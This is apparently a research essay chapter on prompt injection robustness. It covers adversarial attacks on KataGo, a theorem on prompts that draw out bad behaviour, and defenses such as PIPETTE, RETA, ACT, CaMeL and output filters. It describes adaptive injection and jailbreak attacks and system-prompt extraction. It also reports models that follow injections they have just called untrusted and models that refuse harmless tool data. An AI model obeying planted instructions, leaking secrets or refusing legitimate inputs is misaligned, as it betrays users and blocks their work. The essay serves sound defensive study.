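KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. It learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary trained against frozen copies of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's weights.

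The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending games early, while the adversary was ahead on points. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a fixed rule that prevented KataGo from passing too soon, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

A second adversary exploited a more serious weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo chooses moves by searching possible continuations, and each "visit" adds a position to the search. At 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, KataGo lost 97.3% of games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on expensive home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

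The adversary was a weak Go player that amateurs could beat. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an enormous advantage.

### Did KataGo have the wrong goal?

KataGo's losses to the second adversary look like those of a program that was trying to win but badly misjudged the position. It typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of each game, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture.

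Go also shows why we can't infer a goal from a single outcome. Losing players make moves that help their opponents, but we don't conclude that they were trying to lose. Similarly, when an agent sends a passport number to an attacker, its behavior fits the attacker's goal, but that doesn't show that the agent has adopted that goal.

KataGo did seem to have a faulty concept of the board. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) argues that the best Go programs fail to represent ring-shaped groups, which amateurs easily learn to recognize. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found some support for this inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without, and found that the network's processing differed mainly in a few parts of one layer. Training against the attack changed the same parts.

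A language model might likewise be trying to serve its user but have a faulty concept of who the user is. The Go results support the forgeable-cue explanation more than the idea that a model has learned everything correctly apart from rare exceptions, because KataGo's error was systematic and a person could exploit it repeatedly.

### Why the Go defenses only partly worked

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to fix the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to add positions from the attack to the training games. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defending program took turns improving. For the third, they built a program with a transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, in case the original design was at fault.

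The first defense worked perfectly against the original adversary, which never beat the strongest KataGo network of December 2023. In the nine-round training, each defended program also learned to beat the previous adversary in over 95% of games at 256 visits. New adversaries did much better:

| Defense | New adversary's strategy | Visits per move by defended program | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
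| Added positions, December 2023 network | Induces KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Long ring, from an adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | The same long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Dense board with small groups inside the ring | 65,536 | 78% |

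The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much computation as the program it attacked, but it nearly always lost once that program searched more deeply. However, most of the new attacks were variations on the old ring that people could barely tell apart and found about equally easy to defend against. The programs had learned to handle particular rings but not the general idea. A language model might similarly learn to ignore particular injections without learning what makes them injections.

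The strategy that made KataGo give away two stones is an even closer parallel to prompt injection. Go has a rule against repeating an earlier position, and KataGo's input marks every move this rule forbids. KataGo still gave away the stones in positions where the rule prevented it from taking back what it had lost. Its input included the relevant information, just as a language model's input includes role labels, but KataGo failed to use it properly.

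Tseng and colleagues conclude that much better average performance won't automatically make a system robust. Go should be an easy case for robustness, since the rules are simple, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the program trains against an opponent from the start. If a superhuman Go program can still fail, we shouldn't be surprised when an email assistant does.

Yet not all the Go programs failed quickly. The original ring adversary trained for about 2,200 GPU-days, around 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The search attack on Meta SecAlign needed a median of 37 queries. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the Go adversary had to learn the game from scratch, while the language models that wrote the injections could already write persuasive text. Still, the Go results are better evidence that a system with the right goal can fail than that we should expect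 it to fail within a few dozen tries.

### A theorem about prompts

Some researchers think there is a mathematical reason to expect language models to fail. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out any bad behavior that training has made rare but hasn't removed. They treat the model's probability distribution over text, ℙ, as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

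$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

Here α is the weight of the bad part before the model has read anything. If the model reads a prompt *s*, the odds in favor of the bad part become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

A sentence that the bad part is much more likely to produce raises these odds. Suppose that sentences drawn from the bad part each multiply the odds by at least *e*^β on average (strictly, the average concerns the logarithm). The odds then grow exponentially with the number of sentences, so even a tiny α doesn't protect the model for long. The theorem guarantees a successful prompt of

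$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences, where ε is how close the model's behavior must come to the bad part's guaranteed level of badness. For example, let α be about two in a billion, so that log(1/α) is 20, and let β be 10 and ε be 0.1. The formula gives about 2.4, so three sentences are enough. These values fall within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

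Some common precautions lengthen the attack without preventing it. Under some further assumptions, if the prompt starts with a protective instruction, the length of an attack that is guaranteed to work grows roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. Generating *n* responses and choosing the best-behaved one adds only (log *n*)/β sentences to the attack. With β at 10, choosing from 100 responses adds less than half a sentence.

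### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only to a model with a bad part that stays bad after any prompt and remains distinguishable from the good part as the text gets longer. People sometimes summarize it without this condition, as the claim that some prompt can bring out any behavior with a nonzero probability. That claim doesn't hold for a model that breaks its rules in one response in a million, purely at random, whatever it has read, because no prompt makes the bad behavior more likely.

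Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that they can't extract such parts from a real model, so for their experiments they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used it in place of the bad part. Prompts sampled from this copy made the original model misbehave after a few sentences, about as quickly as the theory predicted. This supports the mixture as a useful approximation for the behaviors they tested, such as a lack of agreeableness, but doesn't show that it fits every model and behavior.

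The theorem doesn't distinguish between roles, so applying it to prompt injection also requires assuming that a sentence affects the odds in the same way whether it comes from the user or a web page. A model that had fully learned the intended rule would treat a web page as information and would not let it change whose instructions the model follows. For text in that role, β would be zero and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that current models fall well short of this, since style affected measurements of the models' internal states far more than role labels did. But that finding is about particular models and doesn't follow from the theorem.

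The theorem also doesn't distinguish a wrong goal from a right goal with limited robustness. It applies both to a model that has mostly learned to serve its user but retains a trace of an older habit and to a model that has learned to obey anyone, because α is above zero in both cases.

### People also fall for tricks

People who sincerely want to protect their employer still open fraudulent emails and pay fake invoices, so it seems unfair to require that a well-meaning model never be fooled.

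Psychologists and linguists distinguish between competence, which is what someone knows or can do, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Someone who knows English grammar can still lose track of a long sentence. A mistake is more likely to be one of performance if it disappears when the task gets easier, for example when the person has more time or a reminder.

Some prompt-injection failures disappear under easier conditions, such as a warning in the prompt or a reminder at the start of the model's reasoning. In those cases the models could resist the attacks but didn't do so by default. That fits a performance failure, although a reminder can also change whose instructions a model prioritizes.

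The comparison with people is also limited because the model's task is harder. An employee who receives 800 versions of the same fraudulent email will become suspicious, whereas many tests reset the model's memory after every attempt. An employee can also phone the supposed sender. A higher failure rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model cares less about its user.

The kind of mistake a system makes is more informative than how often it makes mistakes. Tseng and colleagues call a Go program "human robust" if nobody can trick it into a losing blunder that a person wouldn't make. KataGo fails this test, because novices can learn to avoid the ring. A language model that deletes a file because a document describes the deletion as a required procedure might pass, since a busy employee could make the same mistake. But in the attacks by Ye and colleagues that imitated a model's own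 reasoning, absurd reasons worked almost as well as plausible ones. Few people would fall for the absurd ones, so human error is a poor model for these cases.

### Larger models are not reliably more robust

These failures have not consistently become rarer as models improve, as we would expect if they came only from a lack of general ability. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) cites one study that found that, without special training, larger language models were only modestly and unreliably more robust. Another found that models trained with more computation did worse on jailbreak tests.

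Newer models can also be less robust than their predecessors. In the red-team study of Anthropic's models, the overall attack success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1. The success rate of single-message persuasion rose from 0.42% to 7.63% between the two Fable models. The study attributes much of the increase under another attack, a tree search, to Fable 5.1 refusing fewer requests, but describes the increase under persuasion as a real loss of robustness. Larger models can be less robust too, as Opus 5 resisted Gray Swan's coding attacks less well than the smaller Sonnet 5.

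These results count against the idea that injections succeed simply because models aren't capable enough. They count less against the broader claim that injections exploit ordinary limits of robustness, since the Go program KataGo was also very strong yet had a weakness that amateurs don't share. But something other than ability must explain why one model is more robust than another, most likely the training that each developer chose.

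### Does more time to reason help?

Zaremba and colleagues tested whether models resist attacks better when they reason for longer before answering. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, without training them on the attacks or tasks in the study.

In one group of tests, the prompt told the model to ignore everything between two markers and solve a math problem. The attacker controlled the text between the markers and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. One attack used a program that could revise this text up to 25 times based on the model's responses. Another filled the space between the markers with examples of the wrong behavior. The attacks succeeded less often when the model reasoned for longer, and with enough reasoning the second attack's success rate approached zero.

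They also tested prompt injection directly. They gave the model a factual question and a web page that contained both the answer and injected instructions to output a single fixed word. More reasoning reduced the attack success rate to zero in most settings. The attacker could add more injections but didn't revise them based on the model's responses, so the result doesn't show how well the model would resist an adaptive attack.

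Forty human red-teamers tried to jailbreak o1-preview into producing forbidden content at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the averages for the three levels in between were all close to 16. When the researchers retried successful prompts at the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

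More reasoning didn't always help. It made little difference when the rules were ambiguous, because attackers could find a request that arguably broke no rule. Some attacks got the model to reason less, which made it more vulnerable. At every setting but the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases, and the model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops in those long cases.

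### Later tests of reasoning time

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning can also make smaller open models more robust, but only when the attacker can't see the reasoning. When it was visible, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. They add that hiding the reasoning may not be enough, since models that use tools while reasoning remain vulnerable and attackers may be able to extract the hidden text.

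*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, so models that are already robust should gain the most. In tests on models that accept images, less robust models also benefited from reasoning when attackers could alter the image less.

Results from deployed models are mixed. Against the stronger version of Shade, private reasoning roughly halved the attack's success rate on Sonnet 5 but didn't lower it on Opus 5, though an older model may have answered some of the requests sent to Opus 5.

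If these failures are due to limited robustness, extra time should often help, because a model with the right goal has more chances to catch its mistake. KataGo also benefited from searching more positions, though even 10 million visits per move didn't make it safe. A model with a faulty concept may use the extra time to repeat the same error.

The salient-instructions explanation fits the o1 results less well. A model that followed whatever instruction stood out should follow it more accurately when given more time to reason. Zaremba and colleagues saw this up to a point in one test, where the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven. With very little reasoning, the attack failed, apparently because the model couldn't do what the attacker wanted. With somewhat more, the attack succeeded, and with more still, the model ignored the attacker and solved the user's problem. However,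 the prompt had explicitly told the model to ignore the attacker's text, so the test doesn't show what the model would do without that instruction.

Attack recognition can explain the pattern in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, since a model would reason more successfully about attacks that resemble something it has already learned. Limited robustness can also explain it, because any skill tends to work best on familiar material.

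For the forgeable-cue explanation, it matters whether the model uses extra reasoning time to check where the text came from. In one example from Zaremba and colleagues, o1 first worked out which text was inside the markers, then considered the attacker's answer and rejected it because the instructions said to ignore that text. But they say their work doesn't address a model's ability to separate its input into parts, which they consider necessary for telling data from instructions. Extra reasoning can help a model apply a rule about web pages once it has recognized a web page. If the model has mistaken the page's text for the user's, it may reason at length about how best to follow the page's instructions.

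## What changes in training reveal

Researchers can change how a model is trained and see which attacks still work. If the model has learned to recognize particular attacks, training on more examples of them shouldn't make it much safer, and new kinds of attack should still work. If it has learned whom to serve, it should also resist kinds of attack it wasn't trained on.

Real results tend to fall in between. Google's training of Gemini, for example, stopped nearly all the random-string attacks in the calendar test but few of the attacks written in plain sentences. A model with the right goal and limited robustness would also resist some new attacks and not others. So it matters how much resistance carries over and how new the test attacks are.

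Retraining also tests the capability condition for goal misgeneralization. If a short round of training gets a model to ignore injections it used to follow, its earlier failures on those injections weren't due to inability.

### Fixed collections and attacks made during training

StruQ and SecAlign train on attacks that someone wrote or spliced together beforehand. Madry, Makelov and colleagues set out a different approach for image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). At each step of training, a program searches for the most damaging change to each image, and the classifier then learns to withstand it:

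$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the classifier's weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label, δ for a change from the allowed set Δ, and *L* for the loss. The worst δ depends on θ, so the attacks change whenever the classifier does. Training on a fixed collection replaces the maximum with an average over attacks that never change.

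Suppose a model starts to ignore any passage that contains a certain word. If it trains on a fixed collection of attacks that all contain the word, the loss falls almost to zero and further training does little to teach it a better rule. An attacker that adapts during training will drop the word, its attacks will start working again, and the model will have to learn another rule.

This only helps if the attacker searches well. For text, the attacker is usually another language model, which may keep reusing whatever worked first.

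A program can write attacks either during training or beforehand. In OpenAI's IH-Challenge, the attacker works against the current version of the defending model. Other projects run the attacker against a frozen, undefended model, save the attacks that succeed, and train on them later. When that training starts, the collection is as fixed as SecAlign's, though it may be much larger.

### More attacks, or more kinds of attack

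*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger saved collection produces a safer model. It used two existing attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which each train a language model to write injections. The programs attacked undefended Qwen and Llama models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 560 pairings of a user task with an attacker goal. The pairings came from AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo.

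The researchers then retrained each model in two ways on the attacks that had succeeded. Fine-tuning taught the model to act on a contaminated page as it had on the clean version. In reinforcement learning, the model chose its own actions and was rewarded when it finished the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

The test used 40 AgentDojo cases and three attacks not used in training. One attack was fixed, and the other two were search programs that could make about 250 attempts per case. The table gives the highest of the three success rates, as a share of the 40 cases. The last row is for the attack program that He and colleagues built.

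| Source of training attacks | Qwen: attacks saved | Qwen: reinforcement learning | Qwen: fine-tuning | Llama: attacks saved | Llama: reinforcement learning | Llama: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith supplied more attacks than RL-Hammer for both models, but training on its attacks gave a worse result in three of the four comparisons. The only large difference was with reinforcement learning on Qwen, where attacks succeeded in 19 of the 40 cases after training on PISmith's collection and in 11 after training on RL-Hammer's. The other three comparisons differ by one or two cases.

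The results for the fine-tuned Llama models are also hard to interpret because the models completed only about 16% of ordinary user tasks, down from 40%, and an agent that completes few tasks is hard to hijack. The results show that thousands of extra attacks may not help, but they are too limited to show that extra attacks do harm.

He and colleagues suspect that the attack programs found a few strategies for getting planted text to override the user's request, and then kept rewording them. To check, they had one language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack, reduced the descriptions to 32 basic strategies, and had another language model score from 0 to 1 how fully these explained an attack from outside the collection. As RL-Hammer's collection of successful attacks grew, the score for the unseen fixed attack stayed near 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's scores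 also stopped rising early.

PIPETTE uses the same score to reward variety. If *S* is 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, and *E* is the explanation score, the attack program earns an extra reward of

$$r = S\,(1 - E)$$

A reworded version of a known strategy gets almost no reward, while a successful attack of a new kind gets a reward close to 1. The researchers rebuilt the list of basic strategies every 25 training steps, so a new strategy was no longer rewarded once it became familiar. The explanation scores for the unseen attack eventually reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. The models trained on this collection had the lowest attack success rates in all four comparisons.

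PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, so the experiment doesn't fully separate variety from quantity. Drawing the same number of attacks from each collection would have separated the two. Nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgments.

Still, the number of examples is unlikely to explain the reinforcement-learning results on Qwen. PISmith's collection was 67% larger than RL-Hammer's and gave a much worse result, while PIPETTE's was only 16% larger than PISmith's and cut the rate from 47.5% to 20.0%. A model that had learned from its first few thousand examples whose instructions to follow wouldn't need to see so many strategies, so the benefit of variety is some evidence that the model learned to recognize attacks. But varied examples also rule out other shortcuts, such as relying on a particular style, which makes this evidence weaker.

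### Checking the action instead of the text

Earlier in 2026, the same four researchers argued in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that most defenses depend on text the attacker controls. Detectors, prompt wording and trained models all respond to features of that text, so the attacker can reword it until it passes. The attacker can't change the user's request, so the researchers propose checking instead whether the agent's next action follows from that request.

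The first comparison tested seven existing defenses against fixed and adaptive attacks, using the most successful attack of each type for each defense. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The rate rose from 5.7% to 50.0% against the detector PIGuard, and from 4.5% to 25.0% against Meta SecAlign's training method. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average rose by 11.5 percentage points.

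These gaps partly reflect the choice of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks ran on 40 that the researchers picked because the undefended model had already failed on them. Even without a defense, the highest rate rose by about 11 points on Qwen and 4.5 on Llama.

A pilot experiment in the same paper comes close to the ideal test of carry-over. The researchers trained Qwen on a mixture of fixed attacks and attacks generated by RL-Hammer. The average success rate of five kinds of fixed attack held out of training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. But the generated attacks mostly resembled two of those five kinds, so some of the improvement was against attacks like those in training. The success rate of one of the other kinds rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. If the model had learned to ignore commands in tool outputs, it should have improved against all five.

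The researchers then kept the training attacks and taught the model to reason in writing about the user's task before acting. The average rate on the held-back attacks fell further, from 19.6% to 4.2%. The rate against an adaptive search program fell proportionally much less, from 40.0% to 27.5%.

The full method, called RETA, combines varied attacks with reasoning before each action. The model reasons about whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the planned action follows from the user's request alone. Another language model grades this reasoning, and the model being trained receives separate rewards for resisting the attacker and for completing the user's task.

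Training on varied attacks accounts for most of the gain. Against the same search program, Qwen failed in 20 of 40 cases after reinforcement learning on fixed attacks only, in 7 after training on varied generated attacks, and in 3 with the complete method. Across six adaptive attacks, the average attack success rate on Qwen was 2.9% with RETA, 12.5% with Meta SecAlign and 32.1% with no defense. On Llama, the rates were 3.8%, 5.0% and 14.2%, and the difference between RETA and Meta SecAlign was three successful attacks in 240 runs.

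PIPETTE keeps the two checks and adds a reward for individual tokens. For each token *y* that the agent writes, the training program calculates

$$r(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{\pi(y \mid \text{told to follow it})}$$

where π is the model's own probability for the token. Tokens that are more likely under the instruction to ignore the injection earn a higher reward. The method relies on the model already behaving differently when someone points out the planted text and tells it what to do, and He and colleagues expect that even an untrained model could often comply. Training then teaches it to do the same unprompted. To the extent that this works, the model had much of the required ability from the start.

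The next table shows how three models did against the more successful of the two search programs, again as a share of 40 cases. SecOPD, another recent defense, trains a model to act as it would without the injection.

| Model | Before added training | Other trained defense | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
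| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | none tested | 10.0% |

The result for gpt-oss-20b is the most impressive. OpenAI had already trained the model on its instruction hierarchy, but the search program still succeeded in 37 of 40 cases. After PIPETTE training, the program succeeded in four. The model completed 49.5% of ordinary tasks after the training, compared with 50.5% before, so a drop in usefulness doesn't explain the improvement.

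In some of RETA's remaining failures that the researchers inspected, the model wrote that the planted request was untrusted and then carried it out. The training graded the reasoning and the final outcome separately and didn't check that each action followed from the reasoning before it, so a model can learn to write the right analysis without always acting on it. Role confusion doesn't explain these cases well, though the paper doesn't report how common they were.

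Other runs failed in the opposite direction, with the model refusing to use harmless information from a tool even though the user's task required it. Distrusting tool outputs in general is a cruder rule than serving the user. Li and colleagues found similar behavior in defended models, which skipped harmless questions.

### How new were the test attacks?

Neither PIPETTE nor RETA trained on the user tasks or attack programs used in its main adaptive tests. The tasks were still somewhat familiar, because AgentDyn shares AgentDojo's general tools for email, calendars, banking and files, and some attacker goals are similar, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

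It is also unclear whether the search programs produced new kinds of attack or reworded old ones, because nobody compared the strategies in the successful test attacks with those in the training data. PIPETTE's explanation of its own success suggests that they overlap. Its collection of training attacks explained the unseen fixed attack better than the other collections did, and the more fully the training attacks explain a test attack, the less new that attack is. PIPETTE may have taught models to recognize a much wider range of attacks without teaching them whom to serve.

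A more informative experiment would leave one strategy out of training entirely and then test only on that strategy. Another would test on the near-target attacks that Gong and colleagues studied, which change a detail of the user's task instead of replacing it. Neither paper includes either experiment.

The attackers were also fairly weak. Most of the search programs in the two papers used language models with about 4 billion parameters to write and judge the attacks. In the PIPETTE tests, the programs ran with their published prompts and had no instructions specific to the defense. They could adjust to the model's responses, but nobody followed the recommendation of Tramèr and colleagues to study the defense and design an attack for it.

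The search succeeded in only 17.5% of cases on undefended Llama, which leaves little for a defense to prevent. In the RETA tests, He and colleagues had obtained 35.0% on the same undefended model, with cases chosen for Llama and somewhat different search settings. A similar search by Nasr and colleagues, which used stronger language models, succeeded almost every time on a larger Llama, with or without Meta SecAlign.

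In both papers, the people who built the defense also ran the tests. That is normal for a first report, but such reports have a poor record. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a platform for comparing defenses, reports that many defenses looked effective at first but later turned out to have limited robustness.

He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger attack budget might raise their rates. They also trained for only one round, which can't expose weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model. The defended Go programs went through nine rounds of training and still lost to new adversaries. The 10% figure is the highest rate that one team's attackers have reached so far, and a stronger attacker could well exceed it.

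### Training the internal state

Both methods above train the model on what it writes. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, instead trained its internal activity. Let *x* be a clean input and *x′* the same input with an injection added. Activation consistency training, or ACT, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_\theta(x')[\ell,t] - h_0(x)[\ell,t]\big\rVert^2$$

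Here *h*_θ is the hidden state of the model in training, *h*₀ is the hidden state of a frozen copy of the original, and ℓ runs over the model's layers. The positions *t* are the last few tokens that both inputs share, usually about six, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. If the loss were zero, the model would begin its answer in the same internal state as if the injection weren't there.

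This target fits the intended behavior closely because it doesn't depend on the injection's content or wording. The examples, however, were a fixed set of 500 SecAlign-style injections. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of each model on the same examples to reproduce the original model's reasoning and answer on the clean input.

They tested five reasoning models on a task where the attacker tries to make the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase. The fixed test used four prewritten types of attack. For the adaptive test, they trained a separate small model to attack each defended model, with about 19,200 practice attempts. Each attacking model then wrote eight attacks for each of 108 new items. The fixed columns below give the share of attempts that succeeded, and the adaptive columns give the share of items with at least one success.

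| Model | ACT: fixed | ACT: adaptive | Output training: fixed | Output training: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 63.0% | 1.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.7% | 59.3% | 2.5% | 94.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.0% | 96.3% | 3.1% | 98.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 49.5% | 17.8% | 42.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.3% | 37.0% | 27.6% | 57.4% |

(Another table in the paper gives 100% for both defended Gemma models under adaptive attack.)

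Without a defense, the adaptive rates were between 91% and 100%, so ACT helped every model except Gemma. But the three models that looked almost immune in the fixed test failed on most items in the adaptive test. Having eight tries doesn't explain this, because at 0.7% per attempt, at least one of eight independent attempts would succeed about 5% of the time, far below the 59.3% measured on the larger Qwen model.

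That model also shows that a fixed test can reveal little about what a model learned in training. Its two defended versions were trained on the same examples, and fixed attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate against both (0.7% and 2.5%), but adaptive attacks succeeded 59.3% and 94.4% of the time. The training objective can matter as much as the choice of attacks in the training data.

The adaptive attacks had the same aim as the attacks in the fixed test and appeared in the same place, at the end of the data. Only their wording could differ. A model that had learned to disregard commands in the data should have resisted them much better, although these results alone can't show whether the model had learned to recognize attacks or generally lacked robustness.

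ACT's developers also ran their own tests, but they trained an attacker against each defended model, which is a more demanding test than the PIPETTE search. The figures of 59.3% for ACT and 10% for PIPETTE therefore don't show that PIPETTE is the better defense. The ACT tests also involved only single exchanges with no tools.

ACT worked much better against jailbreaks. After training on about 100 pairs of plain and disguised harmful requests, three of the five models complied with an adaptive attacker on at most 1% of requests. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell also found a direction in one Qwen model's internal activity that controlled refusal. Adding this direction made the undefended model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it made the defended model comply with them.

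The difference may exist because many models already refuse harmful requests that are stated plainly, so ACT only has to make the model treat a disguised request like a plain one. An injection, by contrast, may be an acceptable request from the wrong source. The researchers report no comparable steering experiment for prompt injection, so their evidence about refusal doesn't show how a model decides whose instructions to follow.

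### Rules outside the model

Other defenses leave the decision to ordinary software. Narisetty and colleagues describe research from 2024 to 2026 as converging on these defenses rather than on training models to refuse injected instructions.

CaMeL, introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan, like a short computer program. The other reads the outside text but can't use tools. He and colleagues tested CaMeL against five fixed attacks on AgentDojo, where it reduced the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 1.7% on the small Qwen model and from 13.5% to 1.3% on Llama. They didn't run adaptive attacks against it.

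CaMeL's protection lowered the Qwen agent's completion of user tasks under attack to 37%, compared with 44% with no defense. Some tasks require an agent to read something before it can decide what to do, and an agent that fixes its plan in advance handles those badly. The RETA comparison by He and colleagues excludes CaMeL partly for this reason. Planning in advance makes the injection irrelevant on some benchmark tasks and cuts the agent off from information it needs on others.

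In CaMeL, the model that reads outside text might report false information, but it has no tools, so it could not send an email even if a planted command completely fooled it. A low attack success rate is therefore compatible with any of the four explanations of what the model has learned.

Output filtering shows the separation even more clearly. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and had an adaptive attacker try to extract them. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells AI testing. The attacker played the user, so the test involved no text planted by a third party.

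Four defenses that consisted only of wording in the prompt all failed within 300 rounds of ten attacks each. A filter that blocked any response containing text from the system prompt let nothing through in three runs of 5,000 attacks.

That perfect score is partly due to the scoring method. The researchers counted a leak only when a response contained exact text from the system prompt, which is also what the filter checked for. Both the scoring and the filter would have missed a response that revealed a secret in paraphrase or in code, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge.

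Even if the filter caught every disguised leak, we would learn nothing from it about Gemini's goals, because it changed none of the model's weights. With no defense, the same model disclosed its entire system prompt by the ninth round. With the filter, the model could still write out the secrets in response to the right prompt, but a few lines of code would keep the answers from the attacker.
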